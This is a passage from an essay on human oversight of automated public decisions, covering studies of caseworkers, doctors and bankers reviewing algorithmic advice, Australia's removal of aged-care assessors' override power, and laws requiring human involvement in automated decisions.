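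For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

Workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have earned the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They declined to investigate 34% of all the reports that carried the label on screen and 43% of those that should not have carried it, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval.

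The workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case in more than half of the reports that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers seem to have noticed real signs of danger that the displayed score did not reflect.

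Families with inflated scores got less protection. A lower true score made workers less likely to investigate a report only in the highest band, and even there they investigated most of the wrongly labelled reports. Those investigations may not all have been mistakes. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the same model would have produced with correct data, and the difference was often small. The call itself may also have given workers a good reason to visit.

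De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past events, so they could not isolate the effect of any one feature of the office. But they observed trained workers handling real allegations, which no laboratory experiment can reproduce. The workers' record counts against the broad form of Green's first claim, that people are unable to oversee algorithms, but is consistent with a narrower claim that they oversee them incompletely.

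### Caseworkers with a chatbot

More recent experiments test the effect of advice written as fluent text. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Such caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and other programmes but do not decide the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Two experts had confirmed the correct answer to every question.

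A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question that looked like a chatbot's answer. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could set how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 57.1% |
| 80–93% correct | 73.2% |
| 96–100% correct | 76.3% |

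Even poor suggestions helped on average, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers often didn't know the answer. But on easy questions, an incorrect suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly on their own, only about 25 would do so after reading the incorrect suggestion.

The same people also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, far above the control group's 22% but well below the 100% they would have scored by copying every suggestion. They had difficulty telling when a suggestion was right, so the problem was not simply deference.

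The participants were not government officials, and Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up. An eligibility worker with a policy manual open might do better. The comparison with copying also requires every question to have one verified answer. Caseworkers couldn't be scored this way on whether a son who sleeps at his mother's house four nights a week lives with her, because that question has no such answer.

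A real chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers inspired the experiment and answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. Its use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes Colorado's test of language models with the adjudicators who decide its unemployment-insurance claims. These officials often have to question a worker and an employer who disagree about why a job ended. One model suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. A second model drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator chose, and she could edit or delete them. In a randomized comparison using real past claims, quality-assurance staff graded the work of adjudicators with and without this help.

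The adjudicators rated the model highly, and their questions were much better than those in the historical files. But adjudicators without the model did just as well and took no longer. An agency that had asked its staff, or compared the new questions with the old ones, would have wrongly credited the model with the improvement. The model may have made adjudicators more alike, which would matter to a government worried about inconsistency.

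The model in Colorado drafted questions but did not recommend who should be paid, so the trial cannot show whether adjudicators would have caught a wrong recommendation. The trial does give a reason to distrust reviewers' reports that a tool is helping them.

### When review adds more mistakes than it removes

Suppose software decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the 500 mistakes, or 300. If they also overturn 4% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 380 mistakes, and the agency finishes with 580 wrong decisions instead of 500.

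In general, let e be the share of the system's results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct results that they overturn. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If the system gets 5% of cases wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those errors, review improves accuracy only if reviewers overturn fewer than about 3.2% of the correct results. If the error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.6%. Better software therefore makes it harder for review to improve accuracy, even if the reviewers are as good as before.

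This count gives every mistake equal weight, but a legislature does not have to. If the 300 corrected mistakes were refusals that would have made people lose their homes, and the 380 new ones were small overpayments, most people would probably accept the exchange.

Human reviewers may reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often failed to follow correct advice, and the cadets did not appear any more willing than the public to take it. If that carries over to benefits offices, training reviewers only to be sceptical could reduce how often they follow bad advice without reducing how often they reject good advice, which is the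 more frequent error.

### Overrides that follow a preference

Reviewers' mistakes also affect fairness if they are more common for some groups than others. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money, then used the results to train software that predicted who would work or repay well.

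One version of the software used gender and nationality in its predictions, which favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The other version used neither. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the two versions, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. The researchers told participants whether their version might discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair version of the software than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the software's grades.

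The software still changed whom participants chose, and having a person in charge did not filter out its bias. Without software, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. The fair version removed that preference, while the discriminatory version led participants to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

Participants' own biases also affected their choices. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and did so about as much with the software as without it. The fair version of the software reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. A government that replaced a discriminatory system with a fair one could therefore still get unfair results if it let officials override the system freely and never checked their overrides for patterns of bias.

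In a summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that overseers are "just as likely" to follow a system whether or not its designers made it fair. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow software uncritically.

Other research points to selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, so the experiments did not support automation bias. In a second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, people more readily accepted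 a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) studied officials who deal directly with the public and found that they trusted an AI recommendation when it confirmed their professional judgement. In one sense, such an official keeps her authority because her own view settles the case. But she gets no warning when that view is mistaken, and she may look less hard for contrary evidence once the software agrees with her.

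Overrides by American judges have widened a racial gap in detention. A study of Kentucky bail decisions by Alex Albright, as De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise it, found that the gap grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. If a tool rated 100 Black and 100 white defendants as low risk, and judges overrode the scores of 30 Black and 15 white defendants, 70 Black and 85 white defendants would go home.

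Allegheny County did not show this pattern. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated more of the highest-risk reports about both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. Their decisions on those reports also did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Overrides can worsen inequality but don't always, and an agency can find out whether its own do only by recording who receives them. Australia's health department removed its aged-care assessors' power to override entirely.

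### Information that does not come from the system

The call workers in Allegheny County could see the caller's allegation and the original administrative records. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past welfare contacts as zero, they could still see the correct history in the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason workers corrected for bad scores. The workers had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. It is uncertain whether workers hired later would do as well.

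A reviewer who sees only the software's summary of a case, such as the household size in the grandmother's heating claim, has much less information. She can agree with the refusal or distrust it, but she has no evidence for either.

Explanations from the system itself don't reliably help reviewers catch its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. Some of the model's answers came with a supporting citation. When a doctor had been wrong and the model was right, a citation raised the share who adopted the model's answer from 34% to 77%. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, a citation cut the share who kept their own answer from 92% to 35%.

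Some of that difference may come from the questions, since the model may have found citations more easily for some than for others. The pattern should still worry an agency that attaches a paragraph of policy to each recommendation. The paragraph will help a reviewer who overlooked a rule, but it may also persuade one who read the file correctly to accept a wrong recommendation, especially if the passage is real but does not apply to the claimant.

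Allegheny's workers saw a score with no explanation. The researchers suggest that showing the data behind it might have exposed the glitch, but it might also have led workers to trust the display and stop opening the original records. It might be sensible for reviewers to read the file and record their own view before they see the recommendation, though they may then stick to that view when the software is right.

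All of this takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that workers had time to inspect the records, and they cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on software. None of the experiments with caseworkers, bankers or doctors compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. The case for giving reviewers enough time therefore rests partly on common sense, but it is hard to see how a reviewer with the 58 seconds calculated earlier could even open a family's history.

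### Who takes the blame, and who finds out?

People also consider how their decision will look to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online platform relied less on an AI system's recommendations if they knew that a human-resources evaluator would see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted.

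Those workers apparently did not want to look dependent on a machine. Caseworkers in a benefits office may instead feel pressure to agree with the software, because they can blame it if they accept a wrong result but must defend their own judgement if they reject a right one. Rules can add to this pressure. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to reject a high score but not to accept one, which is understandable where a child might be in danger. Applying the same rule to refusals of home care would discourage officials from helping people whom the software had turned down.

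Protecting reviewers from all blame would probably be a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. An agency might do better to hold reviewers responsible for how carefully they check the file, whatever they decide, and to ask for reasons for accepting a result as well as for rejecting it. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies tested it.

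Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews complained that they never learned whether they or the software had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Only 13 people took part, but most benefits officials must also have trouble finding out who was right. If an official wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may appeal months later to somebody else, and a claimant she wrongly pays has no reason to complain. She may therefore review claims for years without learning which of her overrides helped.

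Practice alone does not seem to teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to do so, even after repeated use and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Earlier research, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that people do rely on an algorithm less after watching it repeatedly make the same mistake. The difference may be partly because a repeated, visible mistake is easier to learn from than occasional bad advice, though the studies may differ in other ways too.

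Some agencies already have the means to give officials better feedback. State and federal teams audit a random sample of American unemployment-insurance decisions every quarter. An agency could tell each official which of her sampled decisions were wrong, as long as the sample included both the system's results that she accepted and those she changed.

It could also test its reviewers before relying on them. Suppose it puts 1,000 test claims through the normal queue, 100 of them with results it knows are wrong. If reviewers correct 60 of these and overturn 90 of the 900 correct results, c is 60% and f is 10%. Review would then reduce mistakes only if the system got more than about 14% of real claims wrong.

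Green would require evidence of this kind before an agency uses the software. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that any human review it promises works. The public must then be able to examine the justification, and the agency may not start until the plan has democratic approval. If the evidence is missing, he thinks the agency should not use the algorithm for the decision, even if a person signs the result.

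## What happened when Australia stopped assessors overriding an aged-care algorithm?

A government may decide to do without officials' overrides if they can add as many mistakes as they remove. Australia ended overrides in home care for older people on 1 November 2025. An assessor still interviews the person, but an algorithm now sets how much public money the person gets, and the assessor cannot change the amount. A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a majority of the Senate wanted assessors to be able to change it again, but the government had not agreed.

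### From an interview to a funding level

The programme, Support at Home, has eight levels of ongoing funding. They run from 10,731 Australian dollars a year at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A one-level mistake changes a person's funding by between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

The assessor works through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Officials told a Senate hearing that a complex case can take three hours and that about 24% of assessments happen over the phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses those that apply to the person.

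An algorithm then processes the answers in three layers, according to *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their needs are already met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and support. The result is either a funding level or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing home support.

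A separate algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the services and the level of help. The assessor writes a support plan to fit the funding.

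Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields. Officials told the senators that the algorithm does not use these notes, though they help the assessor write the plan. Suppose a man's wife lifts him out of bed every morning and tells the assessor that she is waiting for a hip operation. If no question in the tool covers a carer's future health, the assessor can record the operation in a note and mention it in the plan, but it will not affect the man's funding level.

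### What the 2023 trial tested

The department began a three-month trial in April 2023, mainly to collect data for the new classification system. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments, and the department then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the data.

Taylor Fry's reviewers assessed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining funding directly. They did not review the modelling, and they wrote that it was "out of scope" to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The department might still keep a person in charge of the final funding decision, which the reviewers named as an important consideration in their opinion and a limit on it. They thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before letting it affect funding.

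Some tests produced little data despite the large number of participants. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed the depression scale, and the same was true of each of the two incontinence scales. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors also did very few memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

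In October 2025 the department prepared an answer for assessors who asked how anyone knew the algorithm would give the correct result. Its first point was that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. But an algorithm can fit its data closely and still give people too little care, if the assessments it was built on did so.

Aged Care Guide reports that senators learned at another hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. This can be consistent with the figure of 22,002, because the trial tested the questions and gathered data, and the department settled the final algorithm later. The department has since said that more than 200,000 further assessments in 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm.

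A stronger test would have followed people after their assessments to see what care they needed and whether the services they received led to good outcomes. The experts writing in Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, specialists estimated how much support a given set of answers implied. The experts also argue that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound. The errors may compound, but they can also partly cancel out, so only a study of the final results could show the size of the combined error.

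The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* suggests that assessors could still change the tool's results until some time between May and November 2025. If the department recorded those changes, independent clinicians could have checked whether assessors were correcting mistakes or introducing new ones. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results, officials could not answer.

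### Why the department ended the override

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the senators that "the old system wasn't working". People with similar clinical needs had received very different amounts of care, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of the packages assessors approved were at level four, then the highest, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions.

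That gap is large enough that it is reasonable to doubt need alone explains it, but Pugh's figures, like the raw allowance rates of American disability judges, do not adjust for how ill the claimants were. He also cited $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that assessors had given some people more than they needed, though money can go unspent for other reasons. When an MP complained in November 2026 that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year, the aged-care minister mainly blamed a shortage of capacity among care providers.

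An algorithm that treats the same answers in the same way removes one source of inconsistency, but two assessors can still enter different answers for the same person. An assessor on the phone may also miss what a visitor to the house would notice. Pugh acknowledged that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". Ending the override might make the answers less reliable, because an assessor who expects a low result and cannot change it has a reason to describe the person's condition as slightly worse than it is. Nobody has published evidence that assessors do this, but Dutch research on other benefits found that staff could still influence results through the facts they entered.

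On the eve of the change, officials telephoned the organisations that employ assessors and used a script to give a second reason for it. According to the script, section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets such prescriptive criteria for each level that a delegate may not approve a different level, and the new instructions followed "clear legal guidance". Assessors had to accept the level shown on the screen.

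This legal argument depends on a political choice, because the government could have put an exception into the rules. When senators asked who had decided to remove the override, Pugh said the decision was "made by government". Senators heard that it dated from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the phone calls. The department had promised assessors an override in early guidance, according to HelloCare (2026).

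The override button remained in the software because assessors needed it to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and places in residential homes. If an assessor used it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, the system would prompt them for a reason. The department planned to monitor such cases and raise them with the assessor's employer through contract management, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework had the opposite fault, because its software gave officials no choice about cancelling payments even though the law did.

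The department also prepared answers to questions about exceptions. Assessors would not be able to override results for First Nations people, but should consider culturally appropriate tests. The answer on hardship and other extenuating circumstances described the algorithm's three layers. In effect, the scheme had no hardship exception for funding levels.

### A decision "to run the algorithm"

David Pocock, an independent senator, asked the officials what a delegate was for if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, who helps run the programme, answered that the delegate checks that assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. She said that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

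This provides a check on the facts. If an assessor wrongly records that a woman can climb stairs, somebody who notices can have the answer changed, and a delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. But if every answer is accurate and the level still seems far too low, the delegate has nothing to correct and so has less power over the result than the Dutch student-grant officials who could reject what the computer proposed.

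When newspapers reported complaints, the department defended the algorithm by saying it "does not replace assessor input". That is accurate, since the algorithm cannot run without an assessor's answers, but it doesn't address the complaint that assessors supply the facts and have no say in the result.

It was also hard for a delegate to know what she was approving. On 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before the programme began, an official wrote in an email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official added that the Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the third. The third layer consists of regression equations, formulas that give each factor a weight derived from past data. A delegate who had studied section 81-10 therefore could not have calculated the level of someone with compounding factors.

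This weakens the argument that people keep control by writing the rules, since nobody outside the department could trace such a level to a published rule. The official's point is compatible with the complaint about secrecy, because an expert with the equations could have checked a result by hand, but the public did not have them.

### How many people asked for a review?

An older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Two sets of figures for these requests give very different impressions. Pugh gave the first at the Senate hearing, in the first half of 2026, and HelloCare and Aged Care Guide reported the second around June.

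| Requests since 1 November 2025 | Senate hearing | About June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | About 800 | 989 |
| Finished | 181 | 541 |
| Changed | 24 | 132 |
| Upheld | Not given | 92 |
| Withdrawn | Not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | Not given | 102 |

The first figures suggest that 13% of finished requests led to a different decision. A critic could use the second to say that reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. Most of the difference comes from the 317 requests that people withdrew or had no standing to make. If those count as finished, the share of changed decisions in June was 24%. Officials did not make clear whether the 181 in the earlier figures included such requests. If they did, the fair comparison is between 13% and 24%. On that comparison, the share rose as the department worked through the queue. About 450 people were still waiting.

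None of these percentages measures how often the tool is wrong. People who think their level is too low are far more likely to ask for a review than people who are content, and those whose level is too high have little reason to complain. A decision may also change because an answer was corrected or new medical evidence was provided, rather than because the algorithm was at fault. Reviewers presumably have to apply section 81-10 too. If so, they could correct the facts and rerun the calculation, but could not choose a better level themselves.

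Requests for review are also rare. If assessors kept up the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 assessments a year, 989 requests in seven and a half months would amount to fewer than one per hundred assessments. This does not establish that most people were satisfied. Some certainly were, but others were frail, did not know how the algorithm had reached its result, or had given up. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Those cases deserve investigation, though providers benefit when their clients have more money to spend.

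Lynda Henderson, who had helped to design the assessment, said that its questions were sound and that the problem was the "ridiculously simplistic scoring algorithm". She thought the worst thing the government did was to stop assessors overriding it. Scarr read her criticism to the Australian Senate (*Senate Speech*).

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He concluded that assessors have no authority under current law to replace a result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate.

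Anderson also found that public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and he called the tool a "technological black box". In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and offer a way to seek review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. He found that the department had complied with neither recommendation.

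Some of the faults concerned the assessors, whose judgement the department said it relied on. The department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications they needed, and had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. It also made too little use of complaints to find problems in the system, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). These failings make the answers that go into the algorithm less trustworthy, but an assessor without the right qualifications is also poorly placed to overrule it.

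Anderson's most serious finding about final authority is that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. People can only keep control through written rules if they know what the rules do. Anderson also found that the government's information about trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, and that the government had held no meaningful consultation on the current model.

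Anderson's staff did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or work out how often people received a wrong one. They did report individual complaints, including one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such complaints can reveal faults, but without a comparison they cannot show whether assessors would have made fewer mistakes under the old system. Anderson's finding that the administration was unreasonable therefore rests on the department's law, explanations and checks, and would stand even if the algorithm proved fairly accurate.

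He made ten recommendations. The main one was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### What ministers offered instead

The government had begun to respond before the report appeared. In early June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool, but *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reported that the review did not cover human oversight. Around the same time, it became possible to correct errors in an assessment.

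A government can help everyone with the same condition at once by changing the rules. MND Australia, a patient group, said in its April 2026 statement *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* that the tool was failing people with motor neurone disease, which progressively weakens the muscles. A rule giving them all priority would not depend on each person's assessor. But somebody has to bring the problem to a minister's attention, and a person with a rare combination of ordinary illnesses has no national charity to do so. Under the old arrangements, an assessor might have made an exception for that person during the home visit.

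In July the government announced that assessors would be able to refer to the department any results they thought were wrong. Anderson doubted that this would be enough. On 6 October the department published information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. On 16 October the government announced another way to have some decisions reviewed. This appears to be the route for exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

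Under a referral route, the assessor can object to the algorithm's decision but cannot change it. Unlike an override, this would let the department see the doubtful cases together, so it could notice if the algorithm repeatedly gives too little weight to, say, dementia. It would also keep similar cases consistent, which was the reason for ending the override. But the decision would rest with the department that built the tool, and with officials who have not met the older person. Someone whose assessor objected to their level on the first day of the programme would have waited 14 months for the exceptional-circumstances route to open.

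### Why the Senate could not restore the override

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill in June 2026 to let assessors override the algorithm again. The Senate passed it on 2 July, with the Greens and Pocock as co-sponsors, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor party voted against it. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reported that as the bill passed, the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, promised a government mechanism for human oversight, but the opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it.

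The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. It would also require notices to explain how the department had used the tool, and would give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026).

As Aged Care Insite describes it, the override would let assessors raise a person's level but not lower it, which protects older people from assessors who might cut their care. Raising 10,000 people by one level would add between $53 million and $200 million a year to the cost of the scheme. Unless the government increased the budget, that money would have to come from other people, perhaps those still waiting. The department can reasonably worry about this and doubt that assessors who see one client at a time would take it into account. An annual limit on the extra money,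 or an audit of a sample of overrides, would deal with much of the problem without taking the power away from every assessor.

The bill also needed the approval of the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and it had not become law by November 2026, when a Senate committee was still asking for the same change. The committee had been examining Support at Home since 4 November 2025, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program*. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments. Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the senators were also unhappy with a mechanism for people with complex needs, introduced only weeks earlier, which critics thought gave too little flexibility during the assessment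 itself.

Parliament therefore kept its power over the rules, but the Senate could not use that power alone. The override had ended when the new Act and its rules took effect, and restoring it required a new law, which the government opposed. The government controlled the House, and as in McNollgast's model of bureaucratic drift, control of one chamber was enough to preserve the status quo.

Assessors lost the most authority. An assessor is the only person in the system who has met the applicant, and she can still influence the result through the answers she enters, but she can no longer reject it. Ministers removed that power for a reason that voters could judge, and they can restore it. It is harder to defend their removing it before anyone had shown that the algorithm made better decisions than the assessors it overruled.

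The independent review could still test the algorithm by having several experienced clinicians separately assess a few hundred applicants without seeing its results, then comparing their levels with the algorithm's and with each other's. If the clinicians differed by two levels from one another as often as from the algorithm, Pugh's case for consistency would be stronger. If they agreed with one another and the algorithm was usually a level lower, the review would have identified people the department owed between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

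## When does the law require a human decision?

Australia's health department argued that aged-care assessors could not keep their override because the rules for each funding level gave them no discretion. Some legal systems apply similar reasoning and let software decide a claim alone only where the law gives officials no choice. Others let software decide almost anything, as long as a person takes part or can review the result afterwards. A few treat the computer's output as the official's own decision. The difference can determine whether a person ever reads an unclear claim, such as that of the mother whose son sleeps at her house four nights a week.

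### Laws that keep discretion for officials

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the leeway German courts give an authority on judgements they are reluctant to redo, such as the marking of an exam.

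Section 35a protects choices that the legislature meant to leave to a person. It does less for an applicant whose case depends on a vague word. German lawyers distinguish discretion from an "indeterminate legal term" such as "reliability", which an authority must interpret, normally subject to full review by the courts. In principle such a term has one correct reading, much as Dworkin thought hard cases had a right answer. "Lives alone" looks like such a term, so an agency could argue that section 35a allowed software to refuse the mother, even though two careful officials might disagree about whether she lives alone.

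Other German provisions fill part of the gap. An authority that automates its decisions must consider relevant facts that a claimant supplies and the automatic procedure would otherwise miss. A separate rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book Ten of the Social Code, allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This is closer to what the mother needs, because an unusual living arrangement could be such a reason even where officials have no discretion. But someone would have to notice the arrangement, and she has nowhere to mention it on a form with two boxes.

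An agency can avoid section 35a by having an official approve each result, since the decision is then no longer fully automatic. A legislature can also remove the discretion. If it changes "may cancel" to "must cancel after three missed appointments", software can cancel payments without an official. It is hard to call this an abuse, since elected members approved the change. But an official can no longer excuse a jobseeker who misses a morning appointment and turns up that afternoon.

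Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, require human judgement for more than discretionary decisions. An agency may automate a matter if it judges beforehand that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration. If part of the matter does need it, the agency may automate the rest once an official has assessed that part. The software must follow the law and the agency's prewritten processing rules. For example, an official could decide whether the mother lives alone, and software could then calculate the grant and send the letter.

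The phrase about advance judgement is the weak point, because if the agency believed that "lives alone" was a simple yes-or-no question, it would have no reason to send her claim to anyone. Finnish law partly makes up for this by generally letting people ask for a correction free of charge, but that helps only those who realise something has gone wrong.

A similar dispute arose in Estonia, where forest owners must notify the Environmental Board before they fell trees. Software could register a notice without an official reading it, but the courts did not accept this where the law required someone to assess the effect on nature. A right of appeal would have been a poor substitute for that assessment, because reversing the decision would not restore the felled trees.

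### Laws that require a person to take part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has such an effect. The most relevant exception lets EU or national law authorise automated decisions if that law provides suitable safeguards.

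The article expressly guarantees human intervention only where the decision rests on a contract or on consent. Where legislation authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards. Benefits agencies normally act under legislation, so whether a claimant can insist on human intervention depends on her own country's law.

An agency could also try to avoid the rule by employing someone to press a button, like the Dutch student-grant officials of the early 1980s, so that its decisions are not "solely" automated. European data-protection authorities have said in guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. Under the guidance, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

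The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after a German credit agency gave the lender her score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a score therefore takes a legal risk if it calls the result a human decision. But the case involved two separate companies, so it is less certain how the ruling applies to a score that an agency produces for its own staff.

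Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it, let them respond, give them access to a human and allow them to contest the result. The Act sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability claims.

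The Act does not require reviewers to spend a minimum time on each case or catch a minimum share of mistakes. Ministers may make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a government that runs a benefits system could help define the check on that system.

New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), as passed in 2024, defined meaningful human review more specifically, as oversight by people who understand the system's risks, limitations and workings, have been trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2025, so the original text is more useful as a definition than as a guide to agencies' current duties.

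The definition would exclude the Dutch button-pressers and the Australian aged-care delegates who could not change a funding level. But it does not address workload or what the reviewer can see, so a trained reviewer with full authority and 58 seconds for each claim might satisfy it. Experiments with caseworkers and bankers give little reason to trust review that nobody has tested.

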